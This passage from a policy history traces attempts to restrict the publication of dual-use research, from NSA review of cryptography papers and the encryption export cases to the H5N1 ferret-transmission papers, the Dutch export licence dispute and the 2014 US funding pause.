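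The application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office sent it to the defence agencies. On 6 January, three days before the deadline, the Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the work and to report every foreigner who had. The inventors had already given talks in Israel, Europe and the United States, including one at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), recounts how American colleagues called the NSA and a *New York Times* reporter. The government cancelled the order within two days, although nobody officially told Shamir for another month and a half. He believed the NSA had arranged the cancellation. Its cryptologists knew what was already public, while the Army's reviewers apparently hadn't realised that the inventors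 were foreign or that they had been lecturing on the invention for months.

### Inman's case and voluntary review

In a public speech in 1979, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said that publishing cryptographic research harmed national security, and he asked for a dialogue with academics. He warned that he might ask Congress for legal powers if the two sides could not reach an agreement.

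The argument spread to research funding in 1980. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American basic research, had been letting the NSA comment on cryptography proposals. That summer, Inman told the foundation in a letter that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously damage national security. The foundation told Adleman that it couldn't fund the cryptographic part of his work, and Inman called him to offer NSA funding instead. Adleman had reason to hesitate, because the NSA might classify research it paid for.

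The NSF gave Adleman a grant in December after all, with a new condition that he show the foundation any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT rejected the same wording for Rivest's grant, pointing out that its researchers already sent their cryptography papers to the NSA when they sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation negotiated new wording.

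Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected a compulsory system in which authors would have to submit every cryptography paper to the agency. One reason was that they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed, because they hadn't asked for security clearances and so couldn't be shown the evidence.

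In 1981 the study group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any requests for deletions, changes or delay, and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The committee's opinion would not be binding, so the NSA could keep its objection and the author could still publish. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, notes that this was much weaker than the compulsory review Inman had originally wanted.

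Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought reviewers would find it hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed more control. Above all, he thought the agency had misjudged the main danger. Banks and businesses were starting to send valuable data electronically, mostly without protection, and they needed better codes. The Soviet Union had intercepted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture, which helped it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. Davida told the agency to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

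An advisory panel to the NSF agreed with much of this and called the review scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research. The American Mathematical Society publicised the agency's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit papers but didn't check whether they had.

Early counts of submissions to the NSA differ. Wallerstein gives about 46 papers by 1982, while Landau gave 35 in 1983. Both report that the agency challenged only two and settled for changes. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500. The NSA would no longer give exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish after a request from the agency.

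Authors who expected the NSA to object could choose not to submit their papers, so these figures don't show that open cryptography was mostly harmless. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might get past it. The risk was greater when a journal was reviewing the manuscript at the same time, because the journal's referees would already have copies. The agency also had a reason to object rarely, since asking an author without a clearance to delete a passage revealed that the passage mattered.

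The NSA benefited from the scheme even when it had no objections, because researchers were sending it their newest work. Landau thought this was one reason the agency wanted to stay on good terms with them.

In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on encryption by Merkle, who was then working there. Copies had already gone out to other experts, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer who posted it on the internet. George Davida told the *New York Times* that the agency had "bullied the academic community", according to MDWiki's *George Davida*.

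### The Corson panel

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, extended his argument to other fields. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that research on computers, lasers and manufacturing could also harm national security. He suggested that scientists consider this risk during peer review, both before starting research and before publishing it. Officials were already using export rules against conferences. That August, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics meeting in San Diego after the Defense Department objected.

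The national academies had by then asked a panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, to study the problem. The panel reported in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (September 1982) that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces, but that "very little" of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. The Soviet Union got more by buying equipment, spying, and dealing with companies that broke export law.

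Nobody had been able to show the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication caused a loss critical to national security. The panel acknowledged that such losses might still have happened, but intelligence officials were pressing for tighter controls and had good reason to produce an example. The panel thought papers helped the Soviet military so little because Soviet weapon designers were conservative and Soviet secrecy cut them off from the Soviet scientists who read Western journals.

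The panel was more worried about practical know-how, such as the exact steps for making a working computer chip. People generally learn this over months of working in a laboratory, and rarely from a paper, so a long-term visitor could take home more than any journal reader.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four criteria. The table applies them to the RSA paper as it stood in 1977.

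| The panel's criterion | The RSA paper |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to application | Met: the paper described a system that people could use |
| It has direct military applications, or it is dual-use and concerns production techniques | Met: armed forces could encrypt messages with it |
| Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage | Probably not met: Soviet forces already had strong codes and adopted new science slowly |
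| The United States is the only source, or other friendly sources guard it equally well | Met, as far as anyone could tell from published work |

The RSA paper fails the panel's third criterion, so it could be published without restriction. The NSA might have objected that it was also concerned about smaller countries, whose codes it could read and which might now switch to better ones. The panel had concentrated on the Soviet Union and its criteria did not cover those countries, though it warned that problems with developing countries might one day overshadow the Soviet ones.

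If research met all four criteria and would demonstrably lead to military products soon, the panel said the government should consider classifying it. Other research that met the criteria, which the panel called the grey area, would face only mild limits. A research contract could exclude citizens of certain countries from the project. It could also require authors to send a manuscript to the funding agency when they sent it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but no veto. Researchers would know these terms before they accepted the money. The panel wanted officials not to apply export rules to grey-area research, and to count how often they imposed restrictions.

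The panel expected very little research to qualify. Work on monoclonal antibodies was moving fast but offered no significant military advantage, and aerodynamics had military uses but was too mature to give the Soviet Union a quick gain. Parts of microelectronics were the clearest candidates.

The 1982 National Academy of Sciences report *Scientific Communication and National Security* expressed doubt that the NSA's scheme for reviewing cryptography papers would work in other fields. Only a few dozen people did research in cryptography, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused a problem. The NSA also used cryptography itself, so it could tell which papers mattered. No agency had comparable expertise across a field like microelectronics.

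### Directive 189

The Defense Department was considering prepublication review for some of the unclassified research it funded. In 1984 the presidents of Stanford, MIT and the California Institute of Technology warned officials that their universities would be unlikely to accept research on those terms. President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive cites the Corson study's finding that universities were a minor contributor to Soviet gains. It makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded fundamental research and bars agencies from otherwise restricting its conduct or reporting, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

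This was more generous to universities than the panel had been, because it left out the grey area. A funding agency had to decide before awarding a grant whether the work needed classification. If it didn't, the agency couldn't add a 60-day review just because the topic was sensitive. Most universities refused to do classified research on campus, so an agency that classified a project would often have to find someone else to do it.

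Because the directive made an exception for statutes, patent secrecy orders, the Atomic Energy Act and export law still applied, although the export rules came to exempt most fundamental research. The directive did not cover privately funded research. Its definition of fundamental research was also slightly circular, because it covered work whose results scientists "ordinarily" publish and share. A professor who signed a contract letting a sponsor block publication could lose the directive's protection.

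The directive also gave agencies little guidance on what to do when a seemingly harmless project produced a dangerous result. They could try to classify the result retroactively, ask the researchers to withhold it, or allow its publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* later noted that the publications causing the most recent alarm fell outside the areas that classification and export control had traditionally covered.

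### Encryption code in court

By the late 1980s researchers could publish papers on encryption fairly safely, but companies generally needed a licence to export programs that used strong encryption, so many sold a weakened version abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls well, but the government would hold copies of the keys, which police could use with legal authorisation. Cryptographers, companies and civil liberties groups opposed the chip, and few people bought it.

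Congress asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy as a whole. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members obtained clearances and received classified briefings, which the 1981 study group had not had. These members concluded in 1996 that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material. The finding was useful because officials had often suggested that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew.

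The committee's first recommendation, posted to a mailing list in *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996), was that no law should bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. The committee wanted the government to relax export controls step by step but not abolish them, and to let companies easily export products with 56-bit keys. The usual limit for exported software was 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰ possible keys, about a trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find by trying every possibility.

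As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence, so he sued the government. In April 1996 a federal district judge in California held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing rules for encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had just transferred control of most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about Commerce's rules.

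A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, that appeals had no firm deadline, and that applicants had no access to a court. It limited its decision to source code and declined to say that all software is expressive. In September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then changed the rules and the rehearing never took place.

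Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998. In April 2000 a second appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the district court to consider the new version. It also said that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

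These cases left the government some room to control the export of code, although people sometimes cite them as proof that it can't. Code counts as speech in the part of the country covered by the Ohio ruling, but a court might still uphold a licensing system with clear standards, short deadlines and judicial review. Neither case considered a large file of numbers that no human can read, so they are of limited use to anyone challenging the 2026 export controls on AI models.

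New export rules overtook both cases on 14 January 2000. Companies could export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, and programmers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the computer industry saw the new rules as a victory after a long fight.

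### Did the NSA gain time?

The agency gained very little from the attempts to restrict research. Meyer's letter briefly delayed the mailing of the RSA paper, but an August 1977 column in *Scientific American* had already described the method. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Steven Bellovin judges that the voluntary review failed to stop or even slow research.

The National Security Agency couldn't impose full classification on professors, and even that might not have kept their work secret much longer. British government cryptographers had discovered public-key encryption before university researchers did, called it "non-secret encryption", and kept it secret.

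The British cryptographer Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA method in secret in 1973, and a group at MIT found it independently less than four years later. The academics then went well beyond the secret work. Bellovin quotes James Ellis, who had the original British idea, telling Whitfield Diffie, "You did more with it than we did".

Export controls on products probably delayed the spread of strong encryption. Through most of the 1990s, much of the software that American companies sold abroad used keys short enough for a well-equipped agency to find. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of ordinary workstations, and the NSA could presumably do much better. Nobody outside the agency can say how much intelligence it gained this way. Strong encryption also faced other obstacles, since early computers ran RSA slowly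 and its American patent didn't expire until September 2000.

The delay also left civilians less secure. Bellovin gives the example of criminals in the 1990s who made anonymous calls by copying the identities of other people's mobile phones, a practice that cryptographic authentication later prevented. He thinks the NSA "won by losing", because widespread encryption helped it protect the country even if it made foreign messages harder to read. Inman came to a similar view. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he should have worried less about damage to the agency's intelligence collection and taken more interest in how soon the new systems would be available.

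Some of the harm from the export rules appeared long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys designed for 1990s exports, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

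## Review of biology papers before publication, 2001–2013

Biologists had largely stayed out of the Cold War disputes over publication, but an accident in an Australian pest-control project drew them in. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to turn the mousepox virus into an infectious contraceptive for mice, which do serious damage to Australian grain crops. Their modified virus was far deadlier than the natural one. It killed mice of a kind that normally survives mousepox, and about half of the vaccinated mice. The researchers hesitated to publish but decided that other scientists should know this could happen. The *Journal of Virology* published their paper in February 2001.

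Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, for which vaccination is the main defence. Nobody knew whether a similar change would have the same effect in a human virus.

Officials had no obvious point at which to step in. The project wasn't secret, and the danger appeared only when the work was done, so a reviewer of the original proposal would have had little reason to object. A biology paper could also take its readers further than a nuclear physics paper, whose readers would still need factories. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that scientists increasingly obtain a virus by learning how to make it rather than by receiving a sample in the post. Controls on samples do little to stop scientists from obtaining a virus this way.

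In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The next year *Science* published a paper by American scientists who had used Defense Department money to spend three years building live poliovirus without a natural sample. A congressman introduced a resolution accusing the journal of printing a blueprint for terrorists, while other critics called the result scientifically uninteresting. These complaints are hard to combine, because if experts already knew that someone could build the virus, a capable attacker would have learned little from the paper. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, defended publication but conceded that scientists needed to keep talking about security.

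Editors of leading journals met scientists and security officials in Washington in January 2003 and published a joint statement the following month. They agreed that an editor might occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and that the journal should then ask for changes or reject it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. However, an attacker could often use those same details to copy a dangerous experiment. The editors set no test for deciding when the risk of misuse outweighed the need for detail, and an author whose paper they rejected could send it to a journal that hadn't signed.

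### Seven kinds of experiment

A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, tried to be more specific. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that it thought most likely to help someone make a biological weapon, and wanted experts to review them. They were experiments that would:

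1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or similar drugs;
3. make a microbe more virulent, or make a harmless one dangerous;
4. make a disease spread more easily;
5. change which species a microbe can infect;
6. help a microbe escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent into a weapon.

The mousepox work belonged under the first and third headings, but Jackson and Ramshaw hadn't intended to do either. A list of this kind works best when scientists can foresee their results.

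The committee wanted the local committees that already reviewed genetic engineering at universities to review these experiments before they began. It didn't propose banning any of them, and it left decisions about publishing to scientists and journals. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit the report with the phrase "dual use dilemma". Both men later sat on the government's biosecurity board, and they concluded that the idea of dual use had never served its purpose of clearly identifying the research that needed extra scrutiny.

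The Fink committee had also proposed that board, which the government set up in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members came mainly from the life sciences, with others from fields such as law and security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran its meetings. The board advised the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. It could recommend that a journal cut or withhold a paper, but no one, including the department, had to follow its advice.

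The government was slow to use the board's more general advice. In 2007 the members proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, and according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the government had still not officially responded in late 2011. The framework did give the board a working standard. Almost any work on disease could conceivably be misused, so the members reserved their concern for research that others could *directly* misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

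### Two decisions to publish in 2005

One early dispute bypassed the new board, which had not yet held its first meeting. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu at Stanford had modeled mathematically what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, into the American milk supply, and estimated how much various safeguards would help. In May 2005, shortly before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was due to publish their paper, a senior health official called it a road map for terrorists and asked the journal to hold it back.

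Bruce Alberts, the president of the academy, delayed the paper and met government officials. He concluded that the information was already easy to find and that the public would be better protected if people understood the weak points. The paper appeared at the end of June. Giving the analysis only to defenders would have been difficult, because they included thousands of farms, hauliers and dairies as well as state and federal regulators. The Fink committee's list would not have covered the paper, because Wein and Liu had done no experiment.

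The board considered two papers that autumn on the influenza virus that killed around 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Together they identified the genetic traits that had made the virus so deadly, and one described a reconstruction of it. The government, which had funded the research, asked the board whether the benefits of publication outweighed the risk. The members agreed that they did, and *Nature* and *Science* each published one of the papers. Enemark quotes an opinion article in the *New York Times* that called the published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". Kennedy answered that the research could help prevent another pandemic.

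Nobody has publicly traced an attack to either the milk paper or the 1918 papers. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was right, because biological attacks are rare.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu was first found in people in 1997, in Asia. By 2011 about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died, although the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases were missed. People caught it from birds and hardly ever from each other. Virologists didn't know whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, as ordinary flu does.

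Two groups with NIH funding reported making viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study flu because their airways resemble ours. Ron Fouchier's group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, modified H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, at the University of Wisconsin, used a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, and none of its ferrets died, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The work fell under the Fink committee's fourth and fifth headings.

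Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press reported the story. By then *Science* was considering his paper and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's. The government sent both manuscripts to the board.

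In December the members unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. They wanted the journals to report the general result but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. In an article the next month, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s.

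Fouchier had already made the main finding public in Malta, so the board could protect only the details. Directive 189 left unclassified fundamental research unrestricted, so the government couldn't compel anyone to withhold the details without classifying the work. The health department accepted the board's advice and passed it as a request to the authors and editors, who reluctantly agreed to wait. On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this type. The pause eventually lasted about a year.

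Fouchier and his colleagues argued that people with bad intentions didn't need the details, because others had already published ways of making similar viruses. Enemark replies that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. He adds that readers may still fail to follow the instructions because they lack the practical know-how that the Corson panel stressed in 1982.

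### Nobody could share the details safely

The board had always intended some people to have details of the mutations. Health officials could use them to look for the same changes in samples from infected birds, and vaccine researchers might use them too. The government promised to set up a system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need. This would have been a form of managed access, in which a reviewer approves each person who receives sensitive data or methods.

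Fouchier said that he would be perfectly happy with such a system but doubted that it would work. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* quotes an interview in which he said his group had listed well over 100 organisations, and probably 1,000 experts, that ought to have the details. He thought that information shared with more than ten people would soon be "on the street". Steven Bellovin had a similar experience in computer security after he discovered a way to attack the internet's address system. He shared his paper only with trusted colleagues and an emergency response team, but the attack eventually appeared anyway, through a leak or because somebody else found it. Bellovin decided that holding back the paper had mainly delayed the defences.

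In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened manuscripts under tight security and concluded that redacting these two papers was not viable. They saw no way to agree quickly on who should receive the omitted details, who should decide this, and how to send the details securely to laboratories around the world. Some also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since neither research team had used new methods. The group preferred that both papers be published in full, after experts had reviewed the safety of the research and the authors and health officials had explained it to the public.

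Withholding the results also posed a political risk. In 2011 WHO members had agreed to share samples of dangerous flu viruses and, in return, to share in the benefits of the research. Enemark reports that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, warned the biosecurity board that limiting access to the results could endanger this agreement. A government that had supplied samples might question why it should send more if American officials decided which results it could see.

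Keeping the papers unpublished also made them subject to export controls, which mostly exempt published research. Nobody had planned for this. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) describes how American and Dutch controls stopped the researchers from sharing the work freely with colleagues abroad. When the board met again, foreign experts needed special licences from both governments to read the new versions, and had to hand back their paper copies.

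Alberts, who had since become the editor of *Science*, said that his journal's default position was to publish in full until there was a way to get the information to the scientists and health officials who needed it. Daniel Patrone and his colleagues surveyed 127 editors in 27 countries and predicted that most would be reluctant to withhold a dual-use paper without a practical way to find legitimate users and send it to them.

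The H5N1 case doesn't show that such a system is impossible, because officials began designing one only after the papers had reached the journals, while flu was spreading in birds and the press was following events closely. The WHO group thought one might be needed in future, after proper international negotiation.

### The board reverses itself

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board met in private to consider revised manuscripts. The authors had clarified their results and added data, some of which they had first presented in Geneva. The members also heard new information about how H5N1 was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

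The two sides disagreed about the virus itself, as their reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) make clear.

| Question | The majority of 12 | The minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Would Fouchier's paper help someone cause harm soon? | No: the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes: the modified viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
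| Would it help to detect a pandemic? | It might improve the monitoring of flu in birds, people and other mammals | Not soon: monitoring was too slow, and wild viruses might evolve differently |
| Would it help with vaccines? | It might guide decisions on stockpiles and strains | The benefits were unlikely to be fully realised in the near term |

In the published results, none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, which gives the majority some support on the first question. But ferrets are an imperfect guide to people, and virologists disagreed about how the virus would behave in humans.

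The minority had the better argument about monitoring. Even the board's chairman, Paul Keim, had said earlier that he wasn't at all confident of spotting a new virus in time to stop it. The majority claimed only that the data "may" help, and relied partly on the damage that secrecy could do to international cooperation. Countries that sent in samples might resent being denied the results whether or not the mutations were useful.

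The majority also advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let a reader build a virus that was both highly dangerous and easily spread. He had told the meeting about a newer, unpublished result. The board didn't specify whether this was the information it meant, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*.

### Was the meeting slanted?

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. In April somebody leaked a letter he had written to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it. (Osterholm directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, though he declined to comment to its reporters.)

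Osterholm wrote that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the outcome that occurred. He didn't suspect a sinister motive, but he thought they had cared more about getting the government out of a difficult position than about weighing the risks. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, so the decision would affect them. The board had heard from nobody working directly to control H5N1, he added, and the classified briefing was one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever attended. It had left out, for example, the danger that careless researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm's points deserved serious discussion.

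Patterson rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that the board had judged revised papers and new data, not simply reconsidered its December decision, and that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented experts on controlling the disease. She said she had sent the draft agenda to members on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful, and that the board itself was made up of experts chosen for their impartiality.

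Outsiders can't settle the argument about the briefing because the only evidence is still two participants' conflicting accounts. Patterson's answers on procedure are fairly convincing, but the conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Few people knew how hard it would be to repeat the experiments, and most of them worked in the field whose papers were under review. The NIH also had a conflict, since it had funded both studies and planned the meeting where they were judged. Osterholm's advice that the board call on disinterested experts in future is sensible but difficult to follow in a small field.

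The government accepted the board's new recommendations, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The board also repeated that scientists and governments needed to identify risky work before anyone had written a manuscript. The federal government had just adopted that principle in a new policy on funded research.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper was still in the Netherlands. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recalls that the American controversy surprised the Dutch government, and that officials saw an export licence as their only available instrument. A 2009 European Union regulation required a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the EU, whether by post or email, and its list included highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. Nobody in Europe had ever applied the regulation to a scientific manuscript.

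The regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but Dutch officials decided that neither exemption applied. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that Fouchier said his group would never apply for a licence to publish in a journal, because it did not want to create a precedent. Sending the paper without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest after officials held a closed meeting with international scientists and security experts in The Hague. The minister granted the licence on 27 April 2012, citing the American decision among his reasons, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

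Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement and lost in a district court in September 2013. Its lawyer had argued that the methods were well known and that the group had only wanted to understand how a flu virus becomes transmissible between mammals. The judges replied that the group had gone beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that it was new. They considered an airborne virus a practical goal, so they did not count the work as basic research. They also held that scientists couldn't decide for themselves whether their research was basic, because the regulation could prevent the spread of weapons only if its exemptions were narrow.

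Scientists defending a risky paper face an awkward choice under rules like these. Fouchier had defended publication by citing practical benefits for monitoring, vaccines and drugs, but those benefits made it harder to argue that the work was basic research. Similarly, a finding important enough for *Science* is unlikely to be in the public domain already.

An appeals court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. It held that there was no longer a dispute to settle because Fouchier had received his licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen told an interviewer that most people thought the licence requirement was still in force. A scientist who wanted to test it would have to go to court before applying for a licence, and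 risk delaying the paper for years.

The rule was also easy to get around, at least in principle. Van der Bruggen thought that a researcher who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though readers abroad could see the article within minutes. The European Society for Virology (2015) complained that it was unclear whether a European international journal would have been acceptable. The list of viruses also had gaps. In 2013 Fouchier was planning similar experiments on H7N9, a bird flu that had killed 43 people in China that year, and he told CIDRAP News (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that the ruling wouldn't affect them because H7N9 wasn't listed. But he expected that hundreds of harmless papers a year on listed microbes would need permits if every EU country followed the Dutch interpretation.

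Enemark objects that the regulation let officials choose only between censorship and full publication. He proposes a third option, a licence to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists. The government would also send them to every member state of the treaty banning biological weapons, to avoid suspicion that it was hiding a weapons programme. This would answer some of the diplomatic objections to redaction, but it would do little to stop a hostile government, which would receive the findings through its own diplomats. The findings would probably soon spread further, given that Fouchier's list had about 1,000 experts on it.

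In 2013 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a more modest measure, a small permanent board that scientists could consult about security and politics during their research. Van der Bruggen, who worked on the advice, said the government rejected it on the grounds that its export and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. He regretted that neither office was independent. The Netherlands already had a code of conduct on biosecurity. Fouchier had sat on its advisory board in 2007 and had used the code when he planned his H5N1 research. Van der Bruggen saw no hypocrisy in this, because a code can make people think about a problem but can't settle whether they should do a particular experiment.

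### The toxin sequence that stayed out of the database

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, each effective against particular types of the toxin, and the group's tests suggested that no existing antitoxin worked well against this type. Scientists normally put the sequence of a new gene in a public database, but after talking to several federal agencies, Arnon's group published its discovery and withheld the sequence until somebody had developed an effective antitoxin.

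This arrangement was much easier to make than the one for H5N1, because the authors, the journal and the officials all agreed to it. Only one sequence was withheld, and doctors didn't need it to recognise the disease. It was also sensible to keep the sequence secret only until a treatment worked, since officials can tell when that happens.

The secrecy ended sooner than that, and for a different reason. By 2015 the sequence was public, and scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Arnon's group had acted reasonably on its own results, and a delay of a year or two would have been justified if doctors really had lacked a treatment. But the secrecy was based on one laboratory's finding, which other experts couldn't properly check until they had the bacteria or the sequence.

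## Biology controls move to funding and data, 2014–2026

Officials learned from the H5N1 dispute that they could do little about a finished paper. A funding agency has more control before an experiment begins, because it can decline to fund the work, and then there may never be a result to keep secret. But the agency has to guess what the experiment will produce, and the mousepox researchers had guessed wrong about their own experiment.

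### The 2014 funding pause

In July 2014 a series of incidents in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled dangerous microbes revived the argument over H5N1. The White House responded with the first big step on 17 October, when it paused new federal funding for some experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The announcement by the U.S. Government (2014) applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread between them more easily through the air. An agency head could make an exception for urgent work on public health or national security.

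In a Q&A for scientists, the U.S. Government (2014) said that NIH had identified 18 projects and asked the researchers whether the pause applied to them. Contractors had to stop affected work, but existing grantees could choose whether to stop. Scientists could keep testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. The pause also exempted computer studies that involved no actual virus.

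Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long wanted more oversight, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who later criticised the idea of dual-use research, called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction" and saw no evidence that the experiments were so risky. He added that viruses mutate constantly, so it is hard to say when a scientist should anticipate a more dangerous one. Funding officers had to settle that question with each researcher.

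Lipsitch wanted reviewers to ask whether an experiment would help prevent or treat disease enough to justify both its risk and its cost, given that the money could pay for safer research. Reviewing an experiment before funding it lets a funder compare it with a safer way of answering the same question. The biosecurity board (NSABB) reviewed Fouchier's work after it was done, so it could only compare publishing the results with withholding them.

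The government expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year. It allowed six months for advice from the NSABB, which hadn't met for two years, and from a conference at the National Research Council. The NSABB reported in May 2016. White House guidance followed in January 2017, and the health department (HHS) lifted the pause that December, more than three years after it began.

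### Review before funding

The U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) asked agencies to follow the approach the board had recommended. Under the resulting HHS framework, a group of officials from across the department reviewed the risks and benefits of proposed research that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before the department funded it. The term means a microbe that scientists have made more infectious or more harmful and that could probably cause a pandemic.

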